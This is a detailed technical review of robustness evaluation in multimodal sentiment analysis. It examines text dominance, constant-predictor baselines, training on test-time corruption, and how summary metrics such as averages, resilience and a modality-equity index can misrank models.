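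The total follows from the other scores in the same table, because every two-class accuracy for four of their six models is a whole number of clips out of 656 (71.04%, for example, is 466 clips). The test set therefore has 379 negative clips (57.77%) and 277 positive ones (42.23%), and the remaining 30 of its 686 clips are neutral. The 42.29% share in Jiang and colleagues' noise tests fits 277 positive clips out of 655.

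If a model always answers "negative", its precision on the negative class is 379/656 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for that class is

2 × 379 / (656 + 379) = 0.732.

Its F1 for the positive class is 0, because it never finds a positive clip. Weighting the two by class size gives

(379/656) × 0.732 + (277/656) × 0 = 0.423.

A model that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 2 × 277 / (656 + 277) = 0.594 for the positive class and a weighted F1 of (277/656) × 0.594 = 0.251. These match the recurring numbers to the last digit. In general, a model that always gives the same answer, and is right on a share p of the clips, has a weighted F1 of 2p² / (1 + p).

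The same formula explains two scores that recur on MOSEI, 48.5% and 20.1%. They match what a model would get by always answering "positive" or always answering "negative", respectively, on a test set where about 63% of the non-neutral clips are positive. The scores above 70% on MOSEI are therefore better than a constant answer could achieve, but ALMT's 48.5% is not.

Because Lin and colleagues averaged ten seeds, a score of exactly 42.3% means that practically every run always predicted "negative". Scores between 25.1% and 42.3%, such as ITHP's 30.4%, could be averages of runs that settled on different answers. A run's outputs can vary as long as they stay on the same side of zero, which is why some of these methods still correlate very slightly with the ratings.

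Tossing a coin for each MOSI clip would give an F1 of about 50%, so TFR-Net's 58.0%, the best score without text, is only eight points above chance. *Correlation-Decoupled Knowledge Distillation for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities* (2024) also reports weighted F1 on positive and negative clips, so these thresholds help interpret its MOSI results too.

Li and colleagues trained their models on data with the same kinds of gaps as the test data, so a lack of training on missing text can't fully explain the collapse. They report that at a missing rate of 0.9, Self-MM labelled most clips as weakly negative, which gave it a deceptively high accuracy.

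### Larger language models

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with DeBERTaV3-large, which has 434 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. They found that the bigger language model widened the gap between scores with and without text, and concluded that it increases reliance on the words. Of the 13 methods with results for both language models on MOSI, ten have a wider gap with DeBERTa. The table shows F1 in per cent for some of the methods, and "no text" means audio and video alone.

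| Method and dataset | BERT, text alone | BERT, no text | DeBERTa, text alone | DeBERTa, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMT, MOSI | 85.2 | 42.3 | 89.5 | 35.3 |
| MCTN, MOSI | 83.7 | 42.2 | 87.9 | 25.1 |
| LNLN, MOSEI | 84.3 | 71.7 | 87.2 | 70.2 |
| CRA, MOSEI | 84.9 | 73.2 | 87.4 | 72.5 |
| MMIN, MOSEI | 84.6 | 71.0 | 86.0 | 72.4 |

The MOSI results are less dramatic than they look when compared with the constant-predictor scores. MCTN's gap grows by 21 points, but 17 of those come from switching between predicting "negative" for every clip and predicting "positive" for every clip. ALMT's F1 without text falls by seven points, but its correlation without text rises from 0.054 to 0.120, so it can't have become much worse at using voices and faces.

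The MOSEI rows are better evidence because the scores without text are well above chance. The gap there grows from 12.6 to 17.0 points for LNLN and from 11.7 to 14.9 for CRA, and stays at 13.6 for MMIN. Most of the widening comes from better scores on text. A stronger language model clearly makes the words more useful, but there is little evidence that it also makes a model worse at using voice and face.

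### Why a clean score can't certify the audio and video

Replacing BERT with DeBERTa raises ALMT's clean F1 on MOSI from 84.8% to 89.3%. With text alone, the DeBERTa version reaches 89.5%. The whole 4.5-point improvement therefore comes from reading transcripts better, which the clean multimodal scores alone don't show. A system could score 89.3% on clean data whether its audio and video components work well but repeat what the words convey, do nothing, or do slight harm.

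This matters when a product has to fall back on audio or video. A developer who expects the camera to compensate for a failed transcript would get roughly chance performance from most of these methods on MOSI, and clean test scores would not show this. Developers can check for it directly, with little effort, by removing the text and scoring the model again.

Text dominance can also make a model look robust. A model that barely uses the video will lose little when the picture is blurred or missing. This may partly explain why blur did much less damage than background sound in the OpenVNA tests. That robustness is useful if the transcript is always good, but it isn't evidence that the model can handle a bad picture.

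### The reply that words carry most of the sentiment

A defender of these models could answer that they rely on text because it holds most of the evidence. Most MOSI clips are opinions about films, and the words of someone who calls a film terrible already reveal the label. A model that learned to rely mainly on the words would then be working as intended, and its clean score would accurately measure its performance.

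This reply has some support on MOSI. Even MMIN and GCNet, which Zhuang and colleagues trained to cope with missing modalities, were only three to four points more accurate with audio and video alone than a model that always predicts "negative". These weak results may be due to the features as well as the clips, but a lack of training on incomplete input does not explain them.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Make Acoustic and Visual Cues Matter*, attribute the dependence on text to both the data and the training. They argue that older datasets contain too few expressive voices and faces, and that unbalanced labels reward trivial answers. They also argue that a pretrained language model makes it so easy to get the right answer from text that the audio and video components learn little. They built CH-SIMS v2 to address the problems with the data.

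The dataset has 4,402 labelled clips, including 2,281 original CH-SIMS clips with new labels, and 10,161 unlabelled ones. Liu and colleagues looked for clips with expressive voices and faces. In one, the words "What does he like about you" are neutral and the speaker's smile conveys the sentiment. The team also kept the modalities apart more strictly during labelling. Annotators rating the audio heard a version with added noise that blurred the words but kept the rhythm, so they had to judge the voice itself. Even so, the audio ratings were closest to the ratings of the full clips, and the text ratings were furthest away.

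Liu and colleagues then trained a small network on each modality separately and scored each one against the rating of the full clip. The last two rows of the table show models that combine all three modalities. MMIM was the most accurate existing model they tried, and AV-MC is their own.

| Input | Two-class accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.2% | 0.595 |
| Video | 73.1% | 0.485 |
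| Audio, standard features | 56.5% | 0.137 |
| Audio, wav2vec 2.0 features | 60.9% | 0.381 |
| All three, MMIM | 81.0% | 0.707 |
| All three, AV-MC | 82.5% | 0.732 |

The test set has 502 negative and 439 positive clips, so always answering "negative" would be right 53.3% of the time with neutral clips left out. Video alone beats that by about 20 points and comes within about two points of text alone. MMIM is 5.7 points more accurate than the text-only network, but in MissMAC-Bench's MOSI results, all three modalities beat text alone by an average of only 0.7 points.

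These results are evidence against the idea that words carry nearly all the sentiment in any recording. The choice of audio features also matters, since replacing the standard ones with those of a pretrained speech model nearly tripled the correlation. Training matters too. AV-MC learns from extra examples that blend voices and faces from different clips, and it has separate training targets for each modality. Without these two additions, its accuracy was 3.8 points lower, at 78.7%.

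The single-modality networks are simpler than most of the fusion models, so comparing fusion with text alone is inexact. Two fusion models, LF-DNN and Graph-MFN, score about a point below the text-only network. Liu and colleagues also don't remove modalities from the trained fusion models, so their results show that the faces contain useful information but not how much each fusion model uses it.

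The larger caveat is that CH-SIMS v2 selected its clips for their expressive voices and faces, so it shows that such clips exist in quantity, not that they are typical. MOSI is skewed the other way, towards sentiment expressed in words, because its speakers explain their opinions to a camera. MOSI is the better guide for a tool that analyses video reviews, which will mostly process similar clips, while CH-SIMS v2 is better for a companion robot or a call-centre system, which will receive many neutral sentences spoken in an unhappy voice.

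### When the words point the wrong way

A model that relies on the words should do worst when the words are misleading. To examine such clips, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Evaluation of data inconsistency for multi-modal sentiment analysis*, built a test set called DiffEmo from CH-SIMS v2. They counted a clip as conflicting if the ratings of any two single modalities differed by more than 1 on the scale from -1 to +1, which was true of 661 clips, or 15% of the labelled set. From these they picked 173 severe cases by hand and matched them with 173 clips whose modalities agree.

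All eleven fusion models tested did worse on the conflicting clips. The table shows two-class accuracy (%) for four of them.

| Model | Modalities agree | Modalities conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TETFN | 89.4 | 66.1 | 23.3 |
| MulT | 89.1 | 65.6 | 23.5 |
| EF-LSTM | 85.9 | 67.6 | 18.3 |
| TFN | 75.2 | 64.5 | 10.6 |

TETFN is the best of the eleven models when the modalities agree, and EF-LSTM is the best when they conflict, even though it simply joins the raw features at the start. The models had already seen conflicting clips, because the training data contained 488 of them.

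The text rating disagreed with the overall rating more often than the video or audio rating did. Among clips rated positive overall, the text rating contradicted the overall rating in 25.9%, the video rating in 16.8% and the audio rating in 14.5%. The figures for negative clips were similar, at 27.2%, 15.3% and 13.9%. A model that relies on the words will therefore be wrong on these clips more often than one that relies on the voice or face.

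Wang and Wu did not remove the text from their models, so the gaps can't be attributed to text dominance alone. Clips with contradictory signals may be harder for any model, and for people too. Each group has only 173 clips, so differences of a point or two between models on the conflicting clips are too small to rank them. The drop is large in every model, but an ordinary test set, in which about 15% of the clips conflict, would mostly hide it. If TETFN scored 89.4% on the clips that agree and 66.1% on the rest, its average would still be about 86%.

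## Whether models may train on the corruption they are tested on

In several of the tests described so far, the researchers damaged the training clips as well as the test clips. This keeps the model from failing merely because damaged input is unfamiliar, but the test then also measures how well the model has learned one particular kind of damage. Two papers can both report accuracy "at a missing rate of 0.5" after training their models quite differently.

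Researchers can train on clean clips only, on clips with the same corruption as the test (matched training), or on clips whose corruption varies. They also have to decide whether to train a separate model for each severity level or one model for all levels.

### Training protocols in recent papers

Models are often trained on the same kind of corruption they are tested on. Li and colleagues, who built Senti-iFusion, used the same missing patterns in training, validation and test data, although they describe the missingness as completely unknown. Their model gets no advance information about which parts of a clip are missing, but it was trained on clips with the same mix of gaps.

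In *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Double Information Bottleneck*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) replaced or moved 10% of the words and added Gaussian noise to the audio and video in the training, validation and test data. On MOSI, their model DIB lost an average of 0.36% across five measures, while PS-Mixer, an earlier model, lost 8.27%. These figures appear to compare a model trained and tested on clean clips with one trained and tested on noisy clips. If so, they don't show how much a model trained on clean clips would lose when tested on noisy ones.

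In MissBench, Pham and colleagues mask the dataset itself, so a modality that is often missing in the test is also often missing in training. *BALM* (2026), a paper on unequal missing rates, argues that such a modality gets weaker supervision, so the model learns it more slowly and less well. When 60% of transcripts were missing, the MissBench models had fewer transcripts both to learn from and to use in the test, so the drop in their scores combines the two effects.

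*Rethinking Modality Reliability in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Observations* (2026) uses two protocols. In the tests that erase part of each modality, the researchers train methods designed for missing data with the same share missing as in the test, then average the scores over ten missing rates. Each method's average therefore comes from ten versions of it. To reproduce that average, a product would have to measure how much of each clip was missing and switch between ten models.

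In the same tests, MISA and Self-MM train on complete clips, on the grounds that they require complete training input. But Hazarika and colleagues trained both models on damaged text, and Li and colleagues trained both on incomplete clips. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training data as well as design. It is fairer in the paper's other tests, which remove whole modalities, because all the methods there train on complete clips.

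Other researchers train one model on varied corruption. Choi and colleagues draw a new missing rate between 0 and 1 during training, then test the model at ten rates from 0 to 0.9. *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction* (2026) describes dropping modalities at random in training, then testing on each single modality, each pair and a random mixture.

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* has the most elaborate recipe for damaging training clips. The researchers leave 20% of the clips in each batch undamaged. In the rest, they damage one, two or three modalities, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. They delete one or two continuous stretches, which cover 10% to 60% of the sequence in 70% of draws, 60% to 95% in 25%, and all of it in 5%. Early in training they cap the deletions at 30%, then gradually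 raise the cap.

By these figures, only about 3% of training clips lose their whole transcript, assuming each modality is equally likely to be picked. That model therefore rarely trained on clips with no words, which may partly explain why its error jumps between 80% and 100% text deletion, as described in an earlier section. Such clips also contain much less evidence, which could also contribute to the jump.

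Jiang and colleagues add noise to audio and video only in the test clips but corrupt the text in training too. Their scores therefore reflect how well the models handle unfamiliar noise in audio and video, but for text, the modality that matters most, the models have already trained on corrupted data. If the training and test text were corrupted in the same way, about half the training transcripts contained no correct words at the highest intensity. Training on such data can be unstable, which would fit the collapse of four of their eight models under Gaussian noise.

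### Choosing which version of a model to test

Training passes over the data many times, and researchers usually keep the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that scores best on the validation clips. If those clips are damaged, the damage affects which checkpoint they keep. Choi and colleagues pick the checkpoint that does best at a missing rate of 0.5.

Suppose one checkpoint scores 85% on clean clips and 69% at a rate of 0.5, and another scores 83% and 71%. The rule picks the second because it scores higher at 0.5, so the published clean score is two points lower than the same training run could have given. Choosing the checkpoint on clean clips would raise the clean score but probably lower the summary score, because the ten test rates average 0.45, which is close to 0.5.

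Choosing a checkpoint is also noisy on MOSI, which has only 229 validation clips, so each clip accounts for about 0.4 points of accuracy. The words that random masking removes could determine which of two similar checkpoints is chosen.

### What training on the test's corruption does

Hazarika and colleagues compared the same five models with and without such training. In each training batch, they set the text vector to zero in 15% of the clips and added Gaussian noise to it in another 15%. They then repeated the diagnostic checks from the previous section, each of which damages the text of 30% of the test clips in one of these two ways. The table shows how far F1 on MOSI fell from its clean score, in percentage points. MISA's figures again come from the appendix.

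| Model | Missing text, ordinary training | Missing text, robust training | Noisy text, ordinary training | Noisy text, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 11.53 | 11.67 | 9.96 | 10.10 |
| BBFN | 10.55 | 7.28 | 8.58 | 0.16 |
| Self-MM | 11.74 | 9.66 | 8.35 | 0.58 |
| MMIM | 9.37 | 10.48 | 9.55 | 8.88 |
| MulT | 12.17 | 9.63 | 8.99 | 6.13 |

Training on corrupted data removed nearly all of the drop in score caused by noise in BBFN and Self-MM, but much less of the drop caused by missing text. MMIM got worse at handling missing text, and MISA gained nothing on MOSI. On MOSEI, the drop from noise shrank from 8.26 to 0.19 points for MISA and disappeared for MulT, while the drop from missing text stayed between 6.6 and 8.4 points in all five models.

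The difference probably depends on how much of the original information each kind of damage leaves. A vector with noise added still contains the original values, and a network can learn to use them despite the noise, especially when the training noise has the same strength as the test noise and enters at the same point in the network. A vector of zeros contains nothing to recover, so the model has only the voice and face to work from.

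The models seem to have learned little about using audio and video when the text is missing. A model that is right on 83% of MOSI clips with a transcript, and answers "negative" on the 30% without one, would lose about 0.3 × (83 − 58) = 7.5 points of accuracy and slightly more in F1. The best of the five models, BBFN, still lost 7.28 points of F1 after robust training. In the previous section, a constant answer on 30% of the clips lowered the correlation with human ratings by 16%. After robust training, the five models' correlations still fell by 15% to 19% when text was missing, and for three of them the fall was larger than it had been before robust training.

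Where F1 improved, the models may have learned only a better default answer for clips without words. Such a default is unreliable because the most common answer in training may be the wrong one in use. Li and colleagues found that weakly negative clips make up 15.1% of MOSI's training set and 22.2% of its test set.

MissMAC-Bench gives similar results. Lin and colleagues trained their versions of BBFN, MTMD and ALMT with random masking, yet these were among the models that predicted "negative" for every MOSI clip without text.

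Hazarika and colleagues also showed near-immunity only to the kind of noise they tested, which was random numbers added to the model's internal representation of the text. This training does not teach a model to spot a misheard word, such as "set" for "upset".

### The two rules of MissMAC-Bench

Lin and colleagues object to matched training. Their benchmark has two rules:

1. Training must not use any prior knowledge of what will be missing in the test.
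2. The researcher trains each model once and uses the same weights for complete clips and for every pattern of missing modalities.

One argument against training a model at the test's missing rate is that nobody knows in advance which modalities will fail in real use, so the model has an advantage it would not have in a product. Another is that masking clips during training wastes data and makes the training loss unstable.

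The second rule is easy to justify, because a deployed system usually has one set of weights and has to handle whatever input it gets. The rule also prevents researchers from averaging the scores of ten specialised models.

The first rule matters most when whether a modality is missing is related to the class being predicted. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, includes an experiment on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. In the training data, one modality was missing only for patients in one of the two classes, at rates of up to 80%, and in one of the tests it was missing only for patients in the other class. P-Fusion, a standard model that receives a filler value for the missing modality, failed catastrophically because it had learned to use the missing data to predict the class. MultiModN, which skips the missing modality, lost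 only 10%.

A sentiment model could make the same mistake. If unhappy customers in the training data often turned off their cameras, the model might learn that a missing picture means a negative opinion, and then fail with users who turn off their cameras to save data. *ICYM2I* points out that existing methods for handling shifts between training and use ignore changes in what is missing. But the benchmarks discussed here remove modalities at random, so a gap in their data is unrelated to the sentiment. Matched training on random gaps teaches a model how often to expect a gap and what to predict by default, a smaller advantage than in the hospital experiment.

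The benchmark applies its first rule inconsistently. It exempts CPM-Net and GCNet because they need to know the missing pattern during training. Lin and colleagues also train their data-augmentation models on randomly masked clips. The rule must therefore allow some missing data in training as long as it doesn't copy the test, though the paper says at one point that missing modalities should remain "uncertain and unknowable during training".

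The exemption has no obvious effect on the results. On MOSI clips without text, GCNet's predictions correlate with human ratings far better than those of most other methods, but IMDer, which follows both rules, does just as well.

Lin and colleagues let models learn from complete clips before adapting to incomplete ones. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) criticises this practice as possibly unrealistic, noting that the instructions for IMDer's public code are to start from weights trained on the complete dataset and then fine-tune on the same dataset with parts missing. The criticism applies to hospitals, where many patients never had every test, so complete records may not exist. It applies less to sentiment analysis, where developers can train on MOSEI's thousands of complete clips whatever faults they expect later. The paper also found that, on medical data, IMDer and two other specialised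 methods did not reliably beat a simple baseline at various missing rates.

### The case for training on known faults

Engineers can often predict how a product will fail. A telephone helpline has no video, so training its model to rely on faces would be pointless. A company that uses one speech recogniser can run it on the training clips so that the model learns from the recogniser's typical mistakes. Ignoring this information would make the product worse without making the evaluation more trustworthy.

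Training only on clean clips also means assuming that nothing will be missing. For a system that loses its video in a fifth of calls, a rough estimate of the real rate would be a better assumption.

Whether models may train on the test corruption depends on what the test is for. A benchmark for general use should keep its corruption out of training, because future users will have faults that the researchers did not foresee. A test of one product in one setting can allow training on the same kinds of faults, provided they come from measurements of that product. Its developers could train on faults recorded up to a certain date and test on later ones, which would also show whether the pattern of faults was changing. A paper has weak grounds for claiming robustness to real-world conditions if its models were trained and tested on a corruption the researchers invented.

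Researchers can avoid much of the argument by reporting results both with and without the test corruption in training. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025), which covers data other than sentiment clips, reports separate results for modalities missing in both training and testing and for those missing only in testing. It also tests different missing rates in the two stages.

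### Whether robustness carries over to other corruptions

Yuan and colleagues claim, based on their tests with OpenVNA, that training on one kind of damage also protects a model against others. If so, it matters less which kind researchers pick. They trained five models twice, once on ordinary clips and once with extra clips from which they had erased random parts of the features. They then tested both versions on CH-SIMS v2 under the six corruptions from the section on noise. The table shows how the extra training changed two-class accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

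| Corruption in the test | Applied to | Mean change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered erasure (as in training) | Features | +2.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Continuous erasure | Features | +2.1 | 4 of 5 |
| White noise | Audio | +1.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Park sound | Audio | +1.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Impulse noise (specks) | Video | −0.2 | 2 of 5 |
| Gaussian blur | Video | −0.4 | 1 of 5 |

Gains are largest on the corruption used in training and shrink as the test corruption becomes less similar to it. The gains under audio noise are small, about 14 clips for white noise on a test set with 941 non-neutral clips, but they appear in all five models. If the training had no effect on accuracy under white noise, all five models would improve by chance about 3% of the time. The improvement is less clear in F1, which fell under white noise for two of the five models, including T2FN, which gained 0.4 points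 of accuracy but lost 1.6 points of F1.

Training may have helped under audio noise because noisy audio in these tests also causes errors in the transcript, and a garbled transcript somewhat resembles one with missing words. Blur and specks affect only the video, which these models barely use, so there was almost no drop in performance for training to repair. The claim by Yuan and colleagues therefore holds for the two audio corruptions but not for the two video ones.

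Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether robustness to one kind of corruption carries over to others. *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution* (2026) trains a model, UMQ, on Gaussian noise and tests it on Laplace noise and on random erasure. UMQ beat three rival models with the same training and test settings, and the paper concludes that UMQ generalises to unseen noise. Laplace noise is a mild test because, like Gaussian noise, it adds an independent random amount to each number, and it differs mainly in producing extreme values more often. Erasure is a stronger test. Beating rivals shows that UMQ performs better than they do on the new noise, but its accuracy could still be much lower than on the noise it trained on.

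*General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) reports that three audio-visual emotion recognition models trained on masked input all got worse when tested on Gaussian noise. T2DR fell the most, TMDC less, and the paper's own model, GIML, the least. The researchers attribute the difference to how the models handle damaged input. T2DR and TMDC extract their features directly from it, while GIML tries to separate the content from the damage. In a further test with artificial snow in the picture, at the mildest setting, GIML was right on 73.8% of clips and TMDC on 67.1%.

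In these results, robustness carries over best between corruptions that damage similar information in similar ways. Testing a model only on its training corruption, or a similar one, shows little about how it will handle a different fault.

### The cost on clean clips

Training on damaged clips could make a model worse on clean ones, which would matter for any product whose input is usually clean. BALM gives a reason to expect this, since masking makes the training data differ systematically from complete clips. Hazarika and colleagues report that their robust training caused no such loss, but Lin and colleagues say that such training often does. The table shows the change in clean F1, in percentage points, that Hazarika and colleagues measured.

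| Model | MOSI | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|
| MISA | −0.98 | +0.21 |
| BBFN | +0.16 | −0.27 |
| Self-MM | −0.88 | +0.05 |
| MMIM | −1.35 | −1.74 |
| MulT | −0.04 | +0.58 |

Scores fell in six of the ten cases, and the average over all ten fell by 0.4 points. The paper's appendix repeats the experiment with 10% and 20% of training clips damaged instead of 30%. Across the three shares, clean F1 on MOSI was lower than with ordinary training in 14 of 15 comparisons, by about one point on average. The 15 comparisons share five baselines, each averaged over only three runs, so a few baselines that were high by chance could explain part of the pattern. Even so, "no loss" is too strong for MOSI. On MOSEI, clean F1 fell at all three shares for BBFN and MMIM, rose at all three for MulT, and was mixed for the other two models.

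The evidence from Lin and colleagues is weaker than their claim because they compare models they retrained with masking against the scores in the original papers, but they also replaced the audio and video features with ImageBind's. Either change could explain a difference. Comparisons with other published scores are mixed. The ALMT that Lin and colleagues trained with masking has a lower clean F1 (84.8% on MOSI and 84.0% on MOSEI) than the one Huang and colleagues trained without it (85.1% and 85.7%). But their masked BBFN scores higher (84.5% and 86.0%) than the version Hazarika and colleagues trained on clean clips (83.1% and 85.7%).

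The video results from Yuan and colleagues' OpenVNA are a useful cross-check because each pair of models differs only in the extra training. Blur and specks do little harm to these models, so their scores under those corruptions should be close to their clean scores. The extra training lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points under blur and 0.2 under specks. Hazarika and colleagues found a similar average drop in their main results, although they damaged part of each batch, while Yuan and colleagues kept all the original clips and added damaged ones.

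Robust training typically lowers clean test scores by at most one point. That is small next to the eight points it recovered for BBFN under noise, but about as large as the gains that papers often report for new models over old ones on MOSI. Some recent designs try to avoid the loss by keeping complete clips in the training data. For instance, *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* runs each batch through the model both clean and damaged, and penalises the model when its output for the damaged version differs from its output for the clean one.

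## Turning performance under corruption into a single number

Most of the tests described so far score a model at several severities. Plotting the model's performance P(s) against severity s gives a robustness curve. A dozen curves are hard to compare, so papers condense each one into one or two numbers, but different summaries can rank the same models in opposite orders.

In an invented example, model A's accuracy falls evenly from 85% on clean clips to 45% at a missing rate of 0.9, while model B scores 62% at every rate.

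| Missing rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85.0 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| Model B | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

A is more accurate at the six lowest rates, and the two lines cross at about 0.52. Here are five common summaries of the same scores.

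| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | P(0) − P(0.9) | 40.0 points | 0 | B |
| Relative drop | [P(0) − P(0.9)] / P(0) | 47.1% | 0% | B |
| Average | Sum of the ten scores / 10 | 65.0 | 62.0 | A |
| Worst case | Lowest of the ten scores | 45.0 | 62.0 | B |
| Standard deviation | √(average of [P(s) − average]²) | 12.8 | 0 | B |

B is better on four of the five measures, although few people would choose it for a product whose input is usually intact. Both drops and the standard deviation measure only how much the score changes, not how high it is. For a straight line over ten evenly spaced rates, the standard deviation is 0.32 times the absolute drop, so it adds no information. It also ignores direction, so a model that improved from 45% to 85% as the input got worse would have the same standard deviation of 12.8.

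The absolute and relative drops can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 70% to 52% loses 18 points and one that falls from 85% to 65% loses 20, but the first loses a larger share of its score (26% against 24%). The relative drop treats zero as the bottom of the scale, although a model that has learned nothing still gets around half of two-way choices right. Model A's 47% relative drop therefore understates its loss, since at 45% accuracy it does no better than guessing.

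### What an average over severities assumes

The average is the most widely used summary. In OpenVNA, Yuan and colleagues call their version Arbitrary Interval Robustness and define it as the area under the accuracy curve,

∫ acc(σ) dσ, from σ_min to σ_max,

where σ is the severity of the noise. They extended earlier criteria from MultiBench, a 2021 benchmark in which Liang, Lyu and colleagues cover robustness to noisy and missing modalities across several fields, including healthcare and robotics.

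Taken literally, the formula would give scores that can't be compared between types of noise. Blur runs from 0 to 10, so a model that scored 77% at every level would have an area of 770. The amplitude of white noise runs from 0 to 0.10, so a model that scored 62% throughout would have an area of 6.2. The published scores are about 77 and 62, so the toolkit must also divide by the width of the range, which turns the area into an average.

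The toolkit approximates the integral with ten points inside the range, and the choice of points can change which model ranks higher. If model A's line continued to a missing rate of 1.0, it would reach 40.6%. Its average would be 65.0 over the rates 0 to 0.9, 62.8 over ten evenly spaced points strictly between 0 and 1, and 60.6 over the rates 0.1 to 1.0. Model B averages 62.0 in every case, so replacing the clean test with the most severe one puts B ahead.

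The same thing happens with real scores. In MissBench, Pham and colleagues tested six models on MOSI at shared missing rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Below are the two-class accuracies of four of those models, in per cent, with two averages calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Average of 0.3 and 0.5 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | 70.0 | 65.8 | 57.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 |
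| Ada2I | 70.4 | 63.9 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 62.9 |
| RedCore | 68.8 | 65.2 | 61.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 |
| GCNet | 67.6 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 | 64.5 |

A benchmark that stopped at 0.5 would rank MCE first and Ada2I second. Adding the 0.7 test puts RedCore first and Ada2I last.

Which model is best also depends on the type of corruption. In OpenVNA's results on CH-SIMS v2, EMT-DLFR has the best average accuracy under both kinds of feature erasure and under park sound. T2FN, trained without added noise, is best under blur and specks. Under white noise, TPFN beats EMT-DLFR by 0.03 points, equivalent to less than one clip.

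An unweighted average assumes that every severity is equally common. Over the ten rates from 0 to 0.9, it amounts to saying that a tenth of a product's clips arrive intact and another tenth arrive with 90% of their content gone. If a developer knows the real shares, the expected performance is

w(0) × P(0) + w(0.1) × P(0.1) + … + w(0.9) × P(0.9),

where w(s) is the share of clips that arrive at severity s. Suppose that 70% of clips are intact and the rest are spread evenly over the rates from 0.1 to 0.9. Model A would then be right on about 78% of clips and model B on 62%. Because A's line is straight, only the average missing rate matters, and B wins only if the average clip has lost more than 52% of its content.

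A product could also use both models if its software can tell how much of a clip is missing. Using A up to a missing rate of 0.5 and B above that would average 69.1% over the ten rates. Readers couldn't find this option from the two averages alone, which is a good reason for papers to publish the score at every severity as well as the summary.

### Competence and resilience

In MissMAC-Bench, Lin and colleagues give each model two numbers. Competence is its average score across the missing rates, and resilience is the standard deviation of those scores, so a lower resilience figure means a steadier model. They plot the pair as an ellipse centred on the competence and sized by the resilience.

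Like the average, both numbers depend on the range of missing rates. MissMAC-Bench's dataset-level test uses missing rates from 0.1 to 0.7. Over those seven rates, model A has a competence of 67.2 and a resilience of 8.9, compared with 65.0 and 12.8 over the ten rates from 0 to 0.9. The narrower range makes the same model look nearly a third steadier.

A more serious problem is that a constant predictor has perfect resilience, because corrupting the input cannot change its score. Model B could be one, on a test set where 62% of clips are positive.

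DCCA trains the modalities to produce correlated representations. In MissMAC-Bench, it has identical scores on MELD in every published condition when it uses the DeBERTa language model. CRA, which reconstructs missing modalities, also uses DeBERTa here. All figures are per cent.

| Input | CRA accuracy | CRA weighted F1 | DCCA accuracy | DCCA weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three modalities | 62.1 | 60.6 | 48.1 | 31.3 |
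| Text alone | 61.9 | 60.2 | 48.1 | 31.3 |
| Audio and video alone | 48.5 | 35.3 | 48.1 | 31.3 |
| Random loss, MR = 0.7 | 52.5 | 44.9 | 48.1 | 31.3 |
| Random loss, MP = 1.0 | 55.3 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 31.3 |

DCCA's two scores are what a model would get by always predicting the same emotion, one that makes up 48.1% of the test set. Over these five conditions, the standard deviation of DCCA's accuracy is zero and that of CRA's is 5.3 points, but CRA is better in all five.

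Lin and colleagues notice a milder version of this effect. They report that scores vary less on MELD than on IEMOCAP because MELD's emotions are unevenly distributed, which lets models concentrate on the frequent ones. They add that this may reduce generalisation. Low variation on an imbalanced dataset is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Sentiment models can similarly look steady because they learned little in the first place, as GCNet did on CH-SIMS. In MissBench, GCNet's accuracy on that dataset falls from 66.0% at a shared missing rate of 0.3 to 65.1% at 0.7, while MMIN's falls from 78.2% to 67.3%, about twelve times as far. But MMIN is more accurate at all three rates, and its correlation with human ratings is 0.330 even at the highest rate, compared with 0.234 for GCNet at the lowest.

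Resilience is therefore useful only for comparing models that have similar competence and clearly outperform a model that always gives the same answer. Among these, a steadier model is easier to plan around.

### The Modality Equity Index

Pham and colleagues propose a different kind of summary, which measures how evenly a model relies on its three modalities. They train the model with missing data, then score it on clean test clips and on every combination of modalities.

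1. For each modality, take the three inputs that lack it. For text these are audio alone, video alone, and audio with video. Subtract the score on each from the score with everything present.
2. Divide the average of the three drops by their standard deviation (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). Call the result c.
3. Turn the three values of c into shares: p_text = |c_text| / (|c_text| + |c_audio| + |c_video|), and the same for the others.
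4. Compute H = −log(p_text² + p_audio² + p_video²), and then

MEI = (log 3 − H) / log 3.

The paper says that an index of 0 means one modality dominates and 1 means all modalities contribute equally, but its formula gives the opposite. With three equal shares, the sum of squares is 1/3, H is log 3 and the index is 0. With one share of 1 and two of 0, the sum of squares is 1, H is 0 and the index is 1.

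MissBench reports the index as a percentage, typically between 70 and 90 on MOSI and mostly below 25 on IEMOCAP. One of the paper's main findings is that models use the modalities more evenly on MOSI. But if the scores follow the printed formula, the models are dominated by one modality on MOSI and balanced on IEMOCAP.

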